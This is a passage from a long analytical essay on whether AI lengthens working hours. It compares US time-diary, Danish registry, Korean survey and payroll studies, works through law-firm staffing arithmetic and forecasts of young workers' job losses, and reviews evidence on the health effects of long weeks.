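*AI and the Extended Workday*, by Wei Jiang, Junyoung Park, Rachel Xiao and Shen Zhang, uses diaries from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. The December 2025 draft covers 2004 to 2023 and about 124,000 people aged 16 to 65. It leaves out the technology sector to focus on people who use AI rather than those who build it. Its figures for work include work done at home but not commuting.

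The diaries do not record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated the AI exposure of each occupation. They took the most cited 1 per cent of US patents related to AI, about 9,000, and had a language model score how closely each one matched the tasks of each occupation. They added up the scores over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. Management analysts, the official US name for most consultants, came near the top, and barbers and dancers near the bottom.

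Over the whole period, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, after controlling for age, education, family, state and industry. But highly exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, and some had long hours anyway. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, the estimate fell to 1.15 hours. That estimate is for an occupation that rises 50 percentile points in the exposure ranking, and few are likely to have risen that far.

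The ChatGPT analysis used a different measure of exposure, which rates whether the chatbot could help with an occupation's tasks. It compared about 8,100 diaries from 2022 and 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the working week in occupations at the upper quartile of exposure grew by 3.75 hours relative to those at the lower quartile, and leisure shrank by about as much.

This is a very large change for one year. An extra 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of the full sample's average working week of 35.2 hours, and in 2023 only a third of organisations in a McKinsey survey were using generative AI. The estimate is also imprecise, as its margin of error runs from about one hour to more than six and a half. With only two years of diaries, Jiang and colleagues could not check whether hours in the exposed occupations were already rising before ChatGPT.

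Other accounts of the research give different figures. Emory Business, a magazine of Jiang's university, reported that people who move to a job with high AI exposure work 3.5 hours longer a week. The diaries cannot show the effect of changing jobs, because each person in the survey is interviewed only once.

### Productivity, monitoring and bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer days with a standard model of incentives, in which an employer cannot see effort directly and so pays partly by results. In such a model, a worker's effort is

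β·γ/k

Here γ is output per unit of effort, β is the share of output paid to the worker, and *k* is the burden of the work. If AI raises γ by 10 per cent, effort rises by 10 per cent. Employers keep β low when output is a poor guide to effort, because a high β would largely reward luck. Better monitoring lets them raise β, and an increase from 0.2 to 0.25 raises effort by a quarter. The model leaves out competition between colleagues and efforts to look committed.

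To test the first part, Jiang and colleagues used the language model to classify whether each patent would help people in an occupation or replace them. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of this balance, towards helping, was associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week, or 1.3 within occupations. Wages were also about 2 per cent higher within occupations. If AI had mostly replaced people's work, one would expect wages to stagnate or fall.

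The analysis of monitoring covered 65 occupations that people can do from home. Software for supervising staff spread quickly during the pandemic, and some of these occupations are easier to monitor with it than others. From 2020, the working week of employees in the quartile most exposed to such software lengthened by 2.2 hours relative to that of employees in the least exposed quartile. The self-employed, who have no manager watching them, showed no such relationship. The move to home working may itself have lengthened the day in some of these jobs.

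The third test concerned bargaining power. Workers who can easily find another employer should get a larger share of the gains from AI, and can afford more leisure. Where many employers hire for the same occupation, AI's effect on working time was 0.75 hours smaller. Where employers had the most vacancies relative to staff, it was 2.9 hours smaller, enough to cancel the two-hour increase found elsewhere.

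Signalling could produce much the same pattern. In the two-type model, software that lets employers see every long week raises the hours that committed juniors must work, while the self-employed have no superior to impress. Workers with good offers elsewhere also lose less if their employer thinks they are uncommitted, so they gain less from promotion. Jiang and colleagues therefore can't tell the two explanations apart without information the diaries lack, such as who was up for promotion and how long their rivals were working.

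Jiang has described the cause as closer to a status competition. When a new technology reshuffles the job market, she told Emory Business, "you have to pedal extra hard to get ahead or maintain your position". She said the research began after she informally asked doctors, lawyers and investment bankers about their hours and heard that they were working longer. Those conversations make her explanation worth testing, but the paper does not test it.

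It gives some evidence against two other explanations: that people worked longer to cover for colleagues who had lost their jobs, or because they feared losing their own. Employment in exposed occupations did not fall. In reviews on the employment site Glassdoor, workers in more exposed occupations complained more often about surveillance, but not about the risk of losing their jobs. Both findings cover the years up to 2023, before most workers had much reason to expect AI to replace them.

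### Occupations that already worked long hours

Jiang and colleagues also found no increase in working hours after ChatGPT's release in occupations whose members usually worked 45 hours or more a week in 2021. They concluded that AI mainly affects people with more manageable schedules.

If so, the claim about law, banking and consulting would be weaker, since their juniors work far more than 45 hours. But this part of the sample had only 925 people. The estimate is a fall of 1.8 hours a week, with a margin of error from a fall of about 19 hours to a rise of about 15, so it doesn't show whether hours fell or rose.

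The diaries are poorly suited to measuring small groups because each person describes a single day. Someone who was off that day counts as working no hours, so individual figures vary widely. Very busy people may also be less likely to take part. A survey that found a 3.75-hour increase across the whole workforce could easily miss a change of the same size among junior bankers.

### What Danish records show about people who use AI

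Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied actual use of AI instead of exposure to it. In late 2024, they and Denmark's statistics office surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including legal professionals, financial advisers, accountants and software developers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

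A Danish study compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people in the same occupations who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned 4 to 9 per cent more, but the entire gap predated ChatGPT. After the release, neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed relative to those of non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent in either direction, which for hours is about 45 minutes of Denmark's standard 37-hour week. The earnings result was the same for daily users and for people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

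Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier version of the study found an average time saving of 3 per cent, a little over an hour a week. If users had gone home earlier, the records should have shown shorter hours. Instead, 85 per cent of users said they moved the saved time to other tasks, about 30 per cent said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure (respondents could give more than one answer). The saved time went mostly into more work, as the signalling account predicts, but working weeks did not get longer.

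Some of the new work came from overseeing AI use rather than from competition. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks that people described involved checking the software's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of it.

Humlum and Vestergaard's result is more convincing evidence than the American one of how using AI affects a person's recorded hours, but it is less useful for detecting a rat race.

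Official records may not include unpaid evening work. If a salaried lawyer is contracted for 37 hours a week but works 50, the extra 13 may go unrecorded. Hours worked to impress a superior are especially likely to be unpaid.

A rat race would also affect people who don't use AI. If half the associates in a firm start using it and the partners come to expect more from everyone, the other half have to work longer to keep up. A comparison of the two halves could then show no difference, even though everyone was working longer. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

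Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such spillovers in several ways and found that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20 per cent share of all recorded hours in Denmark. A 10 per cent rise in hours per worker in those occupations, roughly the size of the American estimate, would have raised the share to about 21.6 per cent if nothing else had changed. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged AI also fared much like non-users elsewhere. This is evidence against strong pressure from colleagues in the average Danish office, but it may not apply to firms with an up-or-out rule.

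The steady hours also fit the case in the signalling model where the firm keeps the whole gain. Among the Danish users, 97.7 per cent said that AI had not affected their earnings. But an ordinary fixed-hours contract would produce the same result.

### Time saved and time at work

Measured time savings have grown since then. Bick, Blandin and Deming's regular survey of American adults found in late 2024 that 23 per cent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. The time they saved equalled 1.4 per cent of all the hours that Americans worked. By the first quarter of 2026 that share had risen to 2.2 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

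In business and financial occupations, which include management consultants, financial analysts, accountants and many others, the share of working time saved by AI rose from 1.5 per cent to 3.2 per cent in the year to early 2026, according to FRED. These averages include people who don't use AI. A saving of 3.2 per cent is about an hour and a quarter in a 40-hour week, and would be a little over two and a half hours in a junior banker's 81-hour week.

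The survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, so these numbers do not show that working time fell. An analyst who finished a model three hours early and spent those hours on another model would report three hours saved but work as long as before.

The answers are also guesses, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. As evidence, Humlum and Vestergaard cite Becker and colleagues' experiment with experienced software developers.

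In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) of the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how working hours had changed, with separate questions about total hours and time spent actually working, excluding breaks and idle time. They also asked AI users how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took, and how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100.

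Workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported no real change, and a few said that work now took longer. The saving was about one percentage point larger for every ten fewer years of experience. If the same is true in law firms and banks, juniors have more time to spend competing than the averages suggest.

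Suh and Oh found almost no relationship between the time people saved and how much more they produced, and concluded that workers mostly kept the gain as leisure on the job. But the correlation does not show how much of the gain became work. Someone who turned the whole gain into extra work would report no time saved and more output, while someone who took it all as rest would report time saved and the same output. A mixture of such people could produce almost any correlation.

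Their direct measure is better evidence. The share of their time at work that users spent on breaks and idling rose by 1.3 percentage points. If active work fell by 3.8 per cent while people stayed at work just as long, that share should have risen by about three points, so some of the saved time is unaccounted for. Perhaps some users also went home earlier.

Korean office workers who finish early but stay at their desks resemble Reid's consultants who "passed" by appearing to work long hours while doing less. They may stay because their hours serve as a signal, or because their contracts require them to be there until six. Suh and Oh favour a simpler explanation, that many salaried workers have a fixed amount to produce and nothing to gain by producing more. Law associates competing for partnership can gain from producing more, so the Korean result may not apply to them.

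### Random offers of AI assistants

Surveys of users can also mislead because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. In Suh and Oh's data, each additional ten hours in a person's working week was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of using AI for work. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore suggest that AI lengthened the week, when people who work long weeks may just have more reason to try it.

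Randomised trials avoid this by choosing at random who gets the tool. Dillon and colleagues ran one with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Humlum and Vestergaard report that use of the tool in this trial depended heavily on the worker's firm, and that workers used it mainly for things they could do without coordinating with anyone else.

The second finding matters for working hours because much of a junior professional's week depends on other people. An associate can use AI to draft a clause faster but cannot make the client reply sooner. If the tool mostly speeds up solitary work, some of the time it saves will be spent waiting.

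A trial that offers AI to individuals also can't reproduce competition, because partners have little reason to expect more work when only some colleagues have the tool. Even if such a trial found shorter hours, that result might not hold once everyone has it.

### Work in the gaps of the day

The Korean workers said they had more idle time, but staff who used generative AI at one American technology company worked longer hours each day and took on tasks outside their own role, according to Quinn, who covered the research for a technology news site. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying how staff used generative AI at the company, which had about 200 employees.

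The workers did so voluntarily. Harford quotes the researchers as saying that AI made it so easy to begin a task that workers "slipped small amounts of work into moments that had previously been breaks". They also took over work colleagues used to do and kept several tasks running at once. They felt capable and full of momentum while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on their work more broadly, they described feeling busier and less able to switch off.

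This is the clearest description of how absorption can happen, and it does not depend on a promotion contest. If starting a task takes ten seconds instead of ten minutes, a person may start more tasks out of curiosity. Nobody ordered the extra work, but that does not rule out a contest, since Michel's bankers also said they worked hard because they wanted to.

The researchers relied on observation and what people told them at a single company, in an industry that Jiang and colleagues left out. Neither Quinn nor Harford gives a figure for the increase in hours. Technology workers in 2025 also had a particular reason to show they could keep up with AI, since many feared it would replace them.

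Software that logs computer activity covers far more people. ActivTrak's 2026 report on office work drew on 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations. According to CFOtech, the report concluded that AI was making work faster and denser without reducing workloads. ActivTrak's data cover only activity on a computer, so they don't measure the length of a working day and would miss, for example, a lawyer reading a printed contract on the train.

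Satellite images of lit offices offer another way to observe late work. The Essex lecturer used this kind of evidence to argue that fear of AI keeps people at their desks. *Using nighttime light data to assess the impact of AI pilot cities* (2026) applies the method to government offices in China to see whether a programme that promotes AI in selected cities has affected officials' overtime.

Office lighting data does not depend on what workers choose to report, and it captures something close to what a superior would notice, which is whether the office is still in use. But it cannot distinguish one person on a floor from fifty, and it misses the associate who goes home at seven and works until one. It also doesn't show why people stay late. An office may be lit for a deadline or a promotion contest, and government departments have neither clients who pay for speed nor partnerships to award.

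### The studies side by side

| Study | Data | Measure of AI | Change in hours | Did it test signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and the Extended Workday*, after ChatGPT | About 8,100 US time diaries, 2022–2023 | Whether ChatGPT could help with an occupation's tasks | 3.75 more a week from the lower to the upper quartile | No |
| *AI and the Extended Workday*, whole period | About 124,000 US time diaries, 2004–2023 | Match between AI patents and an occupation's tasks | 2.25 more a week, or 1.15 within occupations | No. Its results on monitoring and bargaining power would also fit signalling |
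| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers, with official records to December 2024 | Reported use | None. Rules out changes above 2 per cent | No, but it looked for effects on non-users |
| Bick and colleagues | Quarterly survey of US adults | Reported use | Not measured. Time saved was 2.2 per cent of all hours in early 2026 | No |
| Suh and Oh | 5,512 Korean workers, mid-2025 | Reported use | Users' active working time down 3.8 per cent | No |
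| Ranganathan and Ye | One US technology company, eight months | Observed and reported use | Longer, by workers' own accounts | No |

The studies disagree partly because the American one uses diaries to compare occupations, while the Danish one uses records to compare people within the same occupation. If AI lengthened the week for everyone in an exposed occupation, only the American comparison would show it. But this difference would not explain why the Danish occupations kept the same share of the country's hours. I think it is more likely that the 3.75-hour estimate is too high, either by chance or because something other than AI lengthened the week in exposed occupations in 2023.

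The American diaries stop in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to help with single tasks. None of the measurements of actual hours covers the period since firms began giving whole assignments to AI agents.

### What a proper test would look like

A proper test would take place in a firm with a real promotion contest, such as a large law firm or bank, and would measure all the hours people work, including unpaid ones. The researchers would need to vary who gets AI, who is competing and what superiors can see.

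A law firm could test whether competition among associates affects their hours by introducing an AI tool in stages. It would give the tool to every associate in a randomly chosen third of its practice groups and to a random half of the associates in another third. The remaining groups would wait a year. The most informative group would be the associates without the tool in the mixed groups. In the incentive model that Jiang and colleagues use, these associates' hours should not change, because a colleague's software does not affect their own productivity or pay. If associates are competing for promotion, most of those without the tool would probably work longer to keep up, though some might give up on promotion and work less.

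That would show rivalry, but not that hours themselves serve as a signal, because partners might be rewarding output. To test for a signal, the firm would have to vary what partners know. In some randomly chosen groups, the people who decide on promotions would see associates' hours as usual. In the others, they would see only finished work and reviews from clients and colleagues. If hours are a signal, associates in the first set of groups should fill the time AI saves with more work, and those in the second should take more of it off. If both sets work equally long, either associates are competing on output or the work itself requires the hours.

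The firm could also compare associates with lawyers of similar experience who have left the partnership track. AI should save both groups time on the same kinds of task. Signalling predicts that only the lawyers who left the track will go home earlier. The audition model predicts the same if associates use the time to take on more tasks that reveal their ability.

Promotion decisions would provide a further check. Independent lawyers could grade samples of each associate's work without knowing who wrote it or how long it took. If partners then promoted associates who worked longer hours over others whose work was equally good and brought in as much money, that would be strong evidence that partners treat long hours as a sign of something other than quality or revenue.

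The test would need to run through at least one round of promotions, because a three-month trial might record early adopters' shorter hours and end before partners had raised their expectations.

A study comparing associates with and without an AI tool would need roughly 400 people in each group to detect a two-hour difference in weekly hours, if those hours typically vary by about 10 hours around the average. It would need more if whole teams got the tool together, and some 3,600 in each group if it used one-day diaries like the American ones, where the spread is about 30 hours. No single firm has that many associates at the same stage, but several firms could pool their time sheets, and those that log AI use already hold much of the data.

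Firms have agreed to experiments of this kind before. Boston Consulting Group let Perlow and Porter take consultants off a demanding client's project for a full day every week. Asking partners to choose their successors without seeing the candidates' hours is a bigger request, but a refusal would also be informative.

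## What longer hours mean for forecasts of job losses

To forecast how many jobs AI will eliminate, forecasters usually estimate what share of each occupation's tasks AI could do, multiply it by the number of people in the occupation and add up the results. Channelwise's *How AI is redrawing the map of work* summarises a study that covered 923 occupations in much this way. The study found that AI could automate more than a quarter of the work in law and finance, but less than a tenth in craft and production jobs.

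If AI takes over a quarter of the work, a quarter of the jobs will disappear only if the remaining staff work the same hours as before and their employer wants the same output. Task data do not cover hours or desired output, so forecasters who convert work into jobs usually assume that both stay the same. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, found that published estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5 to 60 per cent. It calls a job threatened when AI could take over a significant part of its tasks, and warns that this does not mean the job will disappear.

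Other forecasts estimate job losses directly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The amount of work AI would have to take over for that to happen depends on how many hours the remaining employees work, which the prediction leaves out. If a bank went from 100 analysts to 50, and those who stayed worked 60 hours a week instead of 50, half the jobs would be gone when AI had taken over only 40 per cent of the hours.

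### Staffing the same work

Take a law firm whose 100 associates each work 50 hours a week, or 5,000 hours in all, and suppose AI raises what they produce in an hour by 25 per cent. The old output now takes 4,000 hours, a saving of 20 per cent. The number of associates the firm needs is

output ÷ (output per hour × hours per associate)

A forecast based on time saved changes only the output per hour, and so predicts 80 associates. The table also changes the other two.

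| Output the firm wants | Total hours a week | Associates at 50 hours | Associates at 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4,000 | 80 | 73 |
| 10 per cent more | 4,400 | 88 | 80 |
| 25 per cent more | 5,000 | 100 | 91 |
| 40 per cent more | 5,600 | 112 | 102 |

The firm may want more output because it has more matters, or because each matter now takes more work. Partners may come to expect a third draft of every contract, or a longer search for precedents. If each matter takes 25 per cent more output, the firm still needs 5,000 hours and can keep all 100 associates on 50-hour weeks. Higher expectations therefore protect jobs, but lengthening the week from 50 hours to 55 removes about one associate in eleven in every row of the table.

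Competition for promotion can cause both longer hours and job losses. When partners judge juniors only on output and AI helps everyone equally, juniors use the whole gain to produce more and their hours stay the same. For example, 100 associates working 50 hours a week would still work 50 hours. If promotion becomes more valuable, they work longer weeks and the firm can manage with fewer of them.

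Higher standards protect jobs only as long as clients will pay for the extra output. If clients refuse to pay for a third draft, partners can go back to two drafts and employ 80 people. Lower prices would encourage clients to buy more legal work, but firms may not lower them. Genre and Parpais of the French central bank reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. These firms expected larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years, with a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their own prices.

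A firm that pays salaries also has a reason to prefer 73 associates working 55 hours a week to 80 working 50. It gets about the same 4,000 hours with seven fewer salaries and desks, and associates spend less time briefing each other. It risks tired associates making mistakes or leaving, but it does not have to pay for the extra five hours if associates work them to win a promotion.

### What total hours can hide

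If output rises by 25 per cent and the week lengthens to 55 hours, the firm has 91 associates who together work about 5,000 hours, the same total as before AI. An economist who looked only at total hours would conclude that AI had displaced nobody, even though the firm has nine fewer jobs. One who looked only at hours per worker could mistake the longer week for evidence that AI had created work.

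If the 91 associates all had contracts for 50 hours and official records left out their unpaid evenings, the records would show 4,550 hours. The lost jobs would show up in that total, but it would look as though AI had taken over 9 per cent of the work, when total hours worked had not fallen. Where records mostly reflect contracts, a steady total is decent evidence of steady employment. The Danish occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied kept the same share of the country's recorded hours up to the end of 2024, which suggests that they had not lost many jobs by then.

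Forecasts based on time saved can therefore be too high or too low. In the table, such a forecast predicts 80 associates, but the outcomes range from 73 to 112. The forecast can also be right by accident. If the firm wants 10 per cent more output and associates work 10 per cent longer, it needs exactly 80 of them, even though the forecast assumed that neither output nor hours would change.

Working hours affect forecasts of job losses most when AI saves little time. In business and financial occupations, AI was saving about 3.2 per cent of working time in early 2026, which a forecaster would translate into a loss of about three jobs in every 100. If the remaining staff also worked 41 hours a week instead of 40, the loss would be nearly six. If everyone instead produced 3.3 per cent more in the same hours, no jobs would be lost. At savings of this size, an error of one hour in the forecast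 working week changes the estimated job losses by about as much as the software does.

### Fewer posts and a larger prize

Job cuts can lengthen hours if a firm cuts junior posts but promotes as many people as before. In the two-type model, committed juniors work 60 hours a week when the prize is worth 200. Suppose nearly all of a firm's 100 juniors are committed, and the number of partners it makes stays the same. AI again raises output per hour by 25 per cent and clients want no extra work, so the firm needs 4,800 hours a week instead of 6,000, or 80 juniors at 60 hours.

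Each of the 80 juniors now has a 25 per cent better chance of becoming a partner, which raises the value of the prize to 250 and the signalling week to about 62.4 hours. At that length, 77 juniors can do the work, which improves their chances again. The number of juniors eventually settles at about 76, each working 63 hours. The time AI saves accounts for 20 of the 24 lost jobs, and stronger competition for partnership accounts for the other four.

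This depends on the firm promoting as many people as before. If it also cut partnerships by a fifth, juniors' chances of promotion and their hours would stay the same. But if there were fewer junior posts elsewhere, losing this one would still be worse, so keeping the job, which is part of the prize, would be worth more. The American time diaries fit this idea, since working time rose least in exposed occupations where employers had the most vacancies. Juniors who expected AI to eliminate the partnerships too would have less reason to compete.

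### Young workers in exposed jobs

The largest body of evidence on junior posts comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment at the firms in the data had grown by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

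Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent.

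These records count full-time jobs, so an analyst who works 40 hours a week and one who works 80 each count as one. Longer weeks could explain part of the gap, if employers needed fewer young people because each one worked more. But 81 people would have to work 23 per cent longer to match the hours of 100. The large increase in the American time diaries, 3.75 hours or about 11 per cent of an average week, would make up roughly half of the missing hours. An increase of 2 per cent, the largest consistent with the Danish records, would make up less than a tenth. Most of the work that the missing juniors would have done must have gone to software or older colleagues, or nobody did it.

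The result is also less secure for the graduates whom law firms, banks and consultancies recruit. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. After they also allowed for interest rates and working from home, it was 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They note that education could be a rival explanation or part of how AI affects employment, since AI may be best at what people learn from formal study. Most American law graduates are over 25 when they start work, and for people aged 26 to 30 the difference was about 5 points before these adjustments and also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

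Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the research was wrong to blame AI for the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and they call their findings descriptive, not causal. In support of AI's role, they point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Those effects began in 2022, which is early given that ChatGPT was only released in November of that year.

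French data show a similar fall in hiring. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 per cent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, compared with 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap narrows with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. However, *Generative AI*, Banque de France's summary of the research, adds that fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and that total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms. If hiring and departures both fall, the number of staff can stay the same while their average age rises.

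The evidence from Canada is weaker. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. However, it could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic recovery, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but some indications that certain people have more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

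A fall in hiring need not raise unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. A graduate who cannot get a job at a bank and sells phones instead still counts as employed. Such moves would fit the payroll records, in which young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI.

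These studies all count people, contracts or hires, and none reports how long the remaining juniors work. They therefore cannot show whether an employer that hired fewer juniors spread the same total hours over fewer people or needed fewer hours in total. Large American law firms have kept adding lawyers, so this question barely applies to them yet.

### If AI can do the whole job

The staffing arithmetic holds only if firms still need people's hours. An AI system that did everything an associate does, for less than an associate's salary, would end the contest for promotion instead of making it fiercer. Firms would stop hiring associates, and nobody would have a reason to work late. On this view, the long hours of the next few years are temporary, and forecasters can ignore them.

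The objection is largely right about the total number of jobs. If AI did 90 per cent of the associates' work, the firm would need only 500 hours a week, from ten people at 50 hours or nine at 55. Assuming a 55-hour week instead of a 50-hour one would then change the forecast by one job in 100, compared with seven when AI saved a fifth of the time.

The contest for promotion ends only when the prize disappears, and that need not happen when AI takes over the juniors' tasks. As long as clients want a person to answer for the advice, firms need partners and have to choose them from somewhere. In the two-type model, suppose juniors gain nothing from an hour of work except a better chance of promotion. With a prize of 200, the signalling week would be 20 hours. If each remaining partner earned far more with AI's help and the prize grew to 1,800, the week would be 60 hours again. A few people would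 then be competing very hard for a large reward by doing work that software could do. A firm would have good reason to find a less wasteful test, such as an exercise without AI, though partners who rose through long hours might be slow to look for one.

If AI could also do the partners' work, there would be no partner jobs to compete for, and this reply would fail. How long the contest lasts therefore depends on how long after replacing juniors AI replaces partners. In November 2026 the best AI agents still mostly failed a test of a junior banker's job, though newer models may already do better.

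A bank could stop hiring analysts once software did their job well and cheaply enough, possibly years before software could replace managing directors. Amodei's five-year forecast runs to 2030 and would still leave half of entry-level jobs. Banks that have cut junior hiring still train their future managers on the job, so the juniors they hire compete for much the same promotions as before.

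## What longer hours mean for workers' welfare, and what could limit them

### Who gains from the saved time

Juniors may not benefit when extra work fills the time AI saves. If partners judge only output, for example, juniors can produce twice as much in the same hours and be no better off. Clients gain if they get better advice or lower fees, and the firm's owners gain if fees don't fall. Juniors who are promoted gain if AI makes a partnership more valuable, but those who aren't promoted work just as long without that gain. Nobody gains if the extra work is a third draft that no client would pay for.

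Large American law firms have become much more profitable since 2019, and their owners, the equity partners, seem to have done best so far. Bloomberg Law's *Non‑Equity Partners Cite Pay Gaps and Burnout in New Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 60 per cent of equity partners were satisfied with their jobs, compared with about 40 per cent of salaried partners. But equity partners may well have been happier before AI too, and much of the profit growth came from higher billing rates.

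The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that workers share in the gains from a technology when it makes firms want to expand and hire, and when workers are organised enough to bargain. Spencer (2024), in *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, objects that their proposed reforms do not include shorter hours. Juniors in these professions are badly placed to bargain for time, even when their skills are scarce, because asking for Fridays off makes an associate look uncommitted in a way that asking for more money does not.

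### Useful hours and hours that only change rank

An hour of work affects only juniors' rank, and is wasted, if every junior at every firm could give it up at the same time without clients noticing or the promotions changing. If contracts would then arrive late or contain more mistakes, the hour is producing something useful.

Juniors' dislike of a long week is not enough to show that the hours are wasteful. In the two-type model, committed juniors work ten hours a week more than they would prefer. Those hours bring them 400 in pay and experience and cost them 440 in effort, a net loss of only 40, before counting any gain to the firm or its clients. The sixtieth hour brings the junior 40 and costs 48, so it would still be worth working overall if the firm and its clients together gained more than 8 from it.

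Working longer to outrank colleagues also harms them. An associate who stays another evening lowers the others' chances of promotion and has no reason to take that into account. Nobody can solve this problem by cutting back alone, so in theory it justifies a collective limit on hours, which can shorten everyone's week at once.

A limit on hours also stops partners from learning which juniors are committed. If a rule capped the week at 50 hours, the less committed juniors would work 50 hours too. If the firm then promoted as many people as before but chose them by lot, the juniors would fare as follows.

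| Share of juniors who are committed | Committed junior, no limit | Committed junior, 50-hour limit | Less committed junior, no limit | Less committed junior, 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1,160 | 1,100 | 800 | 850 |
| 80 per cent | 1,160 | 1,160 | 800 | 910 |
| 90 per cent | 1,160 | 1,180 | 800 | 930 |

The limit makes all juniors better off only if more than 80 per cent of them are committed. Otherwise the committed lose more by sharing the prize than they gain from the extra rest. Elite firms probably recruit mostly committed people, but partners would be worse off in a way the table leaves out, because some of their new colleagues would mind long hours.

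AI could strengthen the case for a limit on hours. In the earlier example where AI makes an hour worth 10 per cent more and doubles the prize, committed juniors work about 72 hours and would prefer 55. A 55-hour limit would benefit all juniors if a little over 70 per cent of them were committed.

### What very long weeks do to the body

People who worked 55 hours a week or more had a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke and a 17 per cent higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours, according to *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021), a study for the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). The study combined these risks with surveys of working hours to estimate that about 745,000 deaths worldwide in 2016 would not have happened if nobody had worked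 such weeks. It found insufficient evidence of harm at 41 to 54 hours, apart from limited evidence of a higher stroke risk at 49 to 54 hours.

The death toll depends on the assumption that long hours cause the illness. Rugulies (2024), in *Working hours and cardiovascular disease*, reviews a dispute about this assumption, in which Kivimäki and colleagues argued that the evidence on heart disease was insufficient. One difficulty is that researchers should count the damage from smoking as an effect of long hours only if people smoke because of the hours, not if smokers merely happen to work longer.

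The extra risk of heart disease from long hours may also be confined to workers of low socioeconomic position. A Danish study of about 146,000 workers found a 27 per cent higher risk for those in low positions who worked more than 48 hours a week, and no increase for those in high or middle positions. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but Kivimäki and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other data. Lawyers and bankers may therefore face little extra risk from their hours.

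The evidence on stroke is a little more worrying for these workers. A 2015 analysis by Kivimäki and colleagues suggested that the risk rises with weekly working hours. A Danish study found no increase in strokes overall but did find more of the kind caused by bleeding, as did a later French study. The WHO and ILO estimates put everyone working more than 55 hours a week in one group, so they cannot show how much worse an 80-hour week is than a 56-hour one.

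*Associations of weekly working hours with biological aging*, a study of 8,550 people, linked very long working weeks to extra deaths through more smoking, higher body weight and shorter sleep. Sleep is the obvious concern for the junior bankers who reported getting about five hours a night.

### Lawyers' mental health

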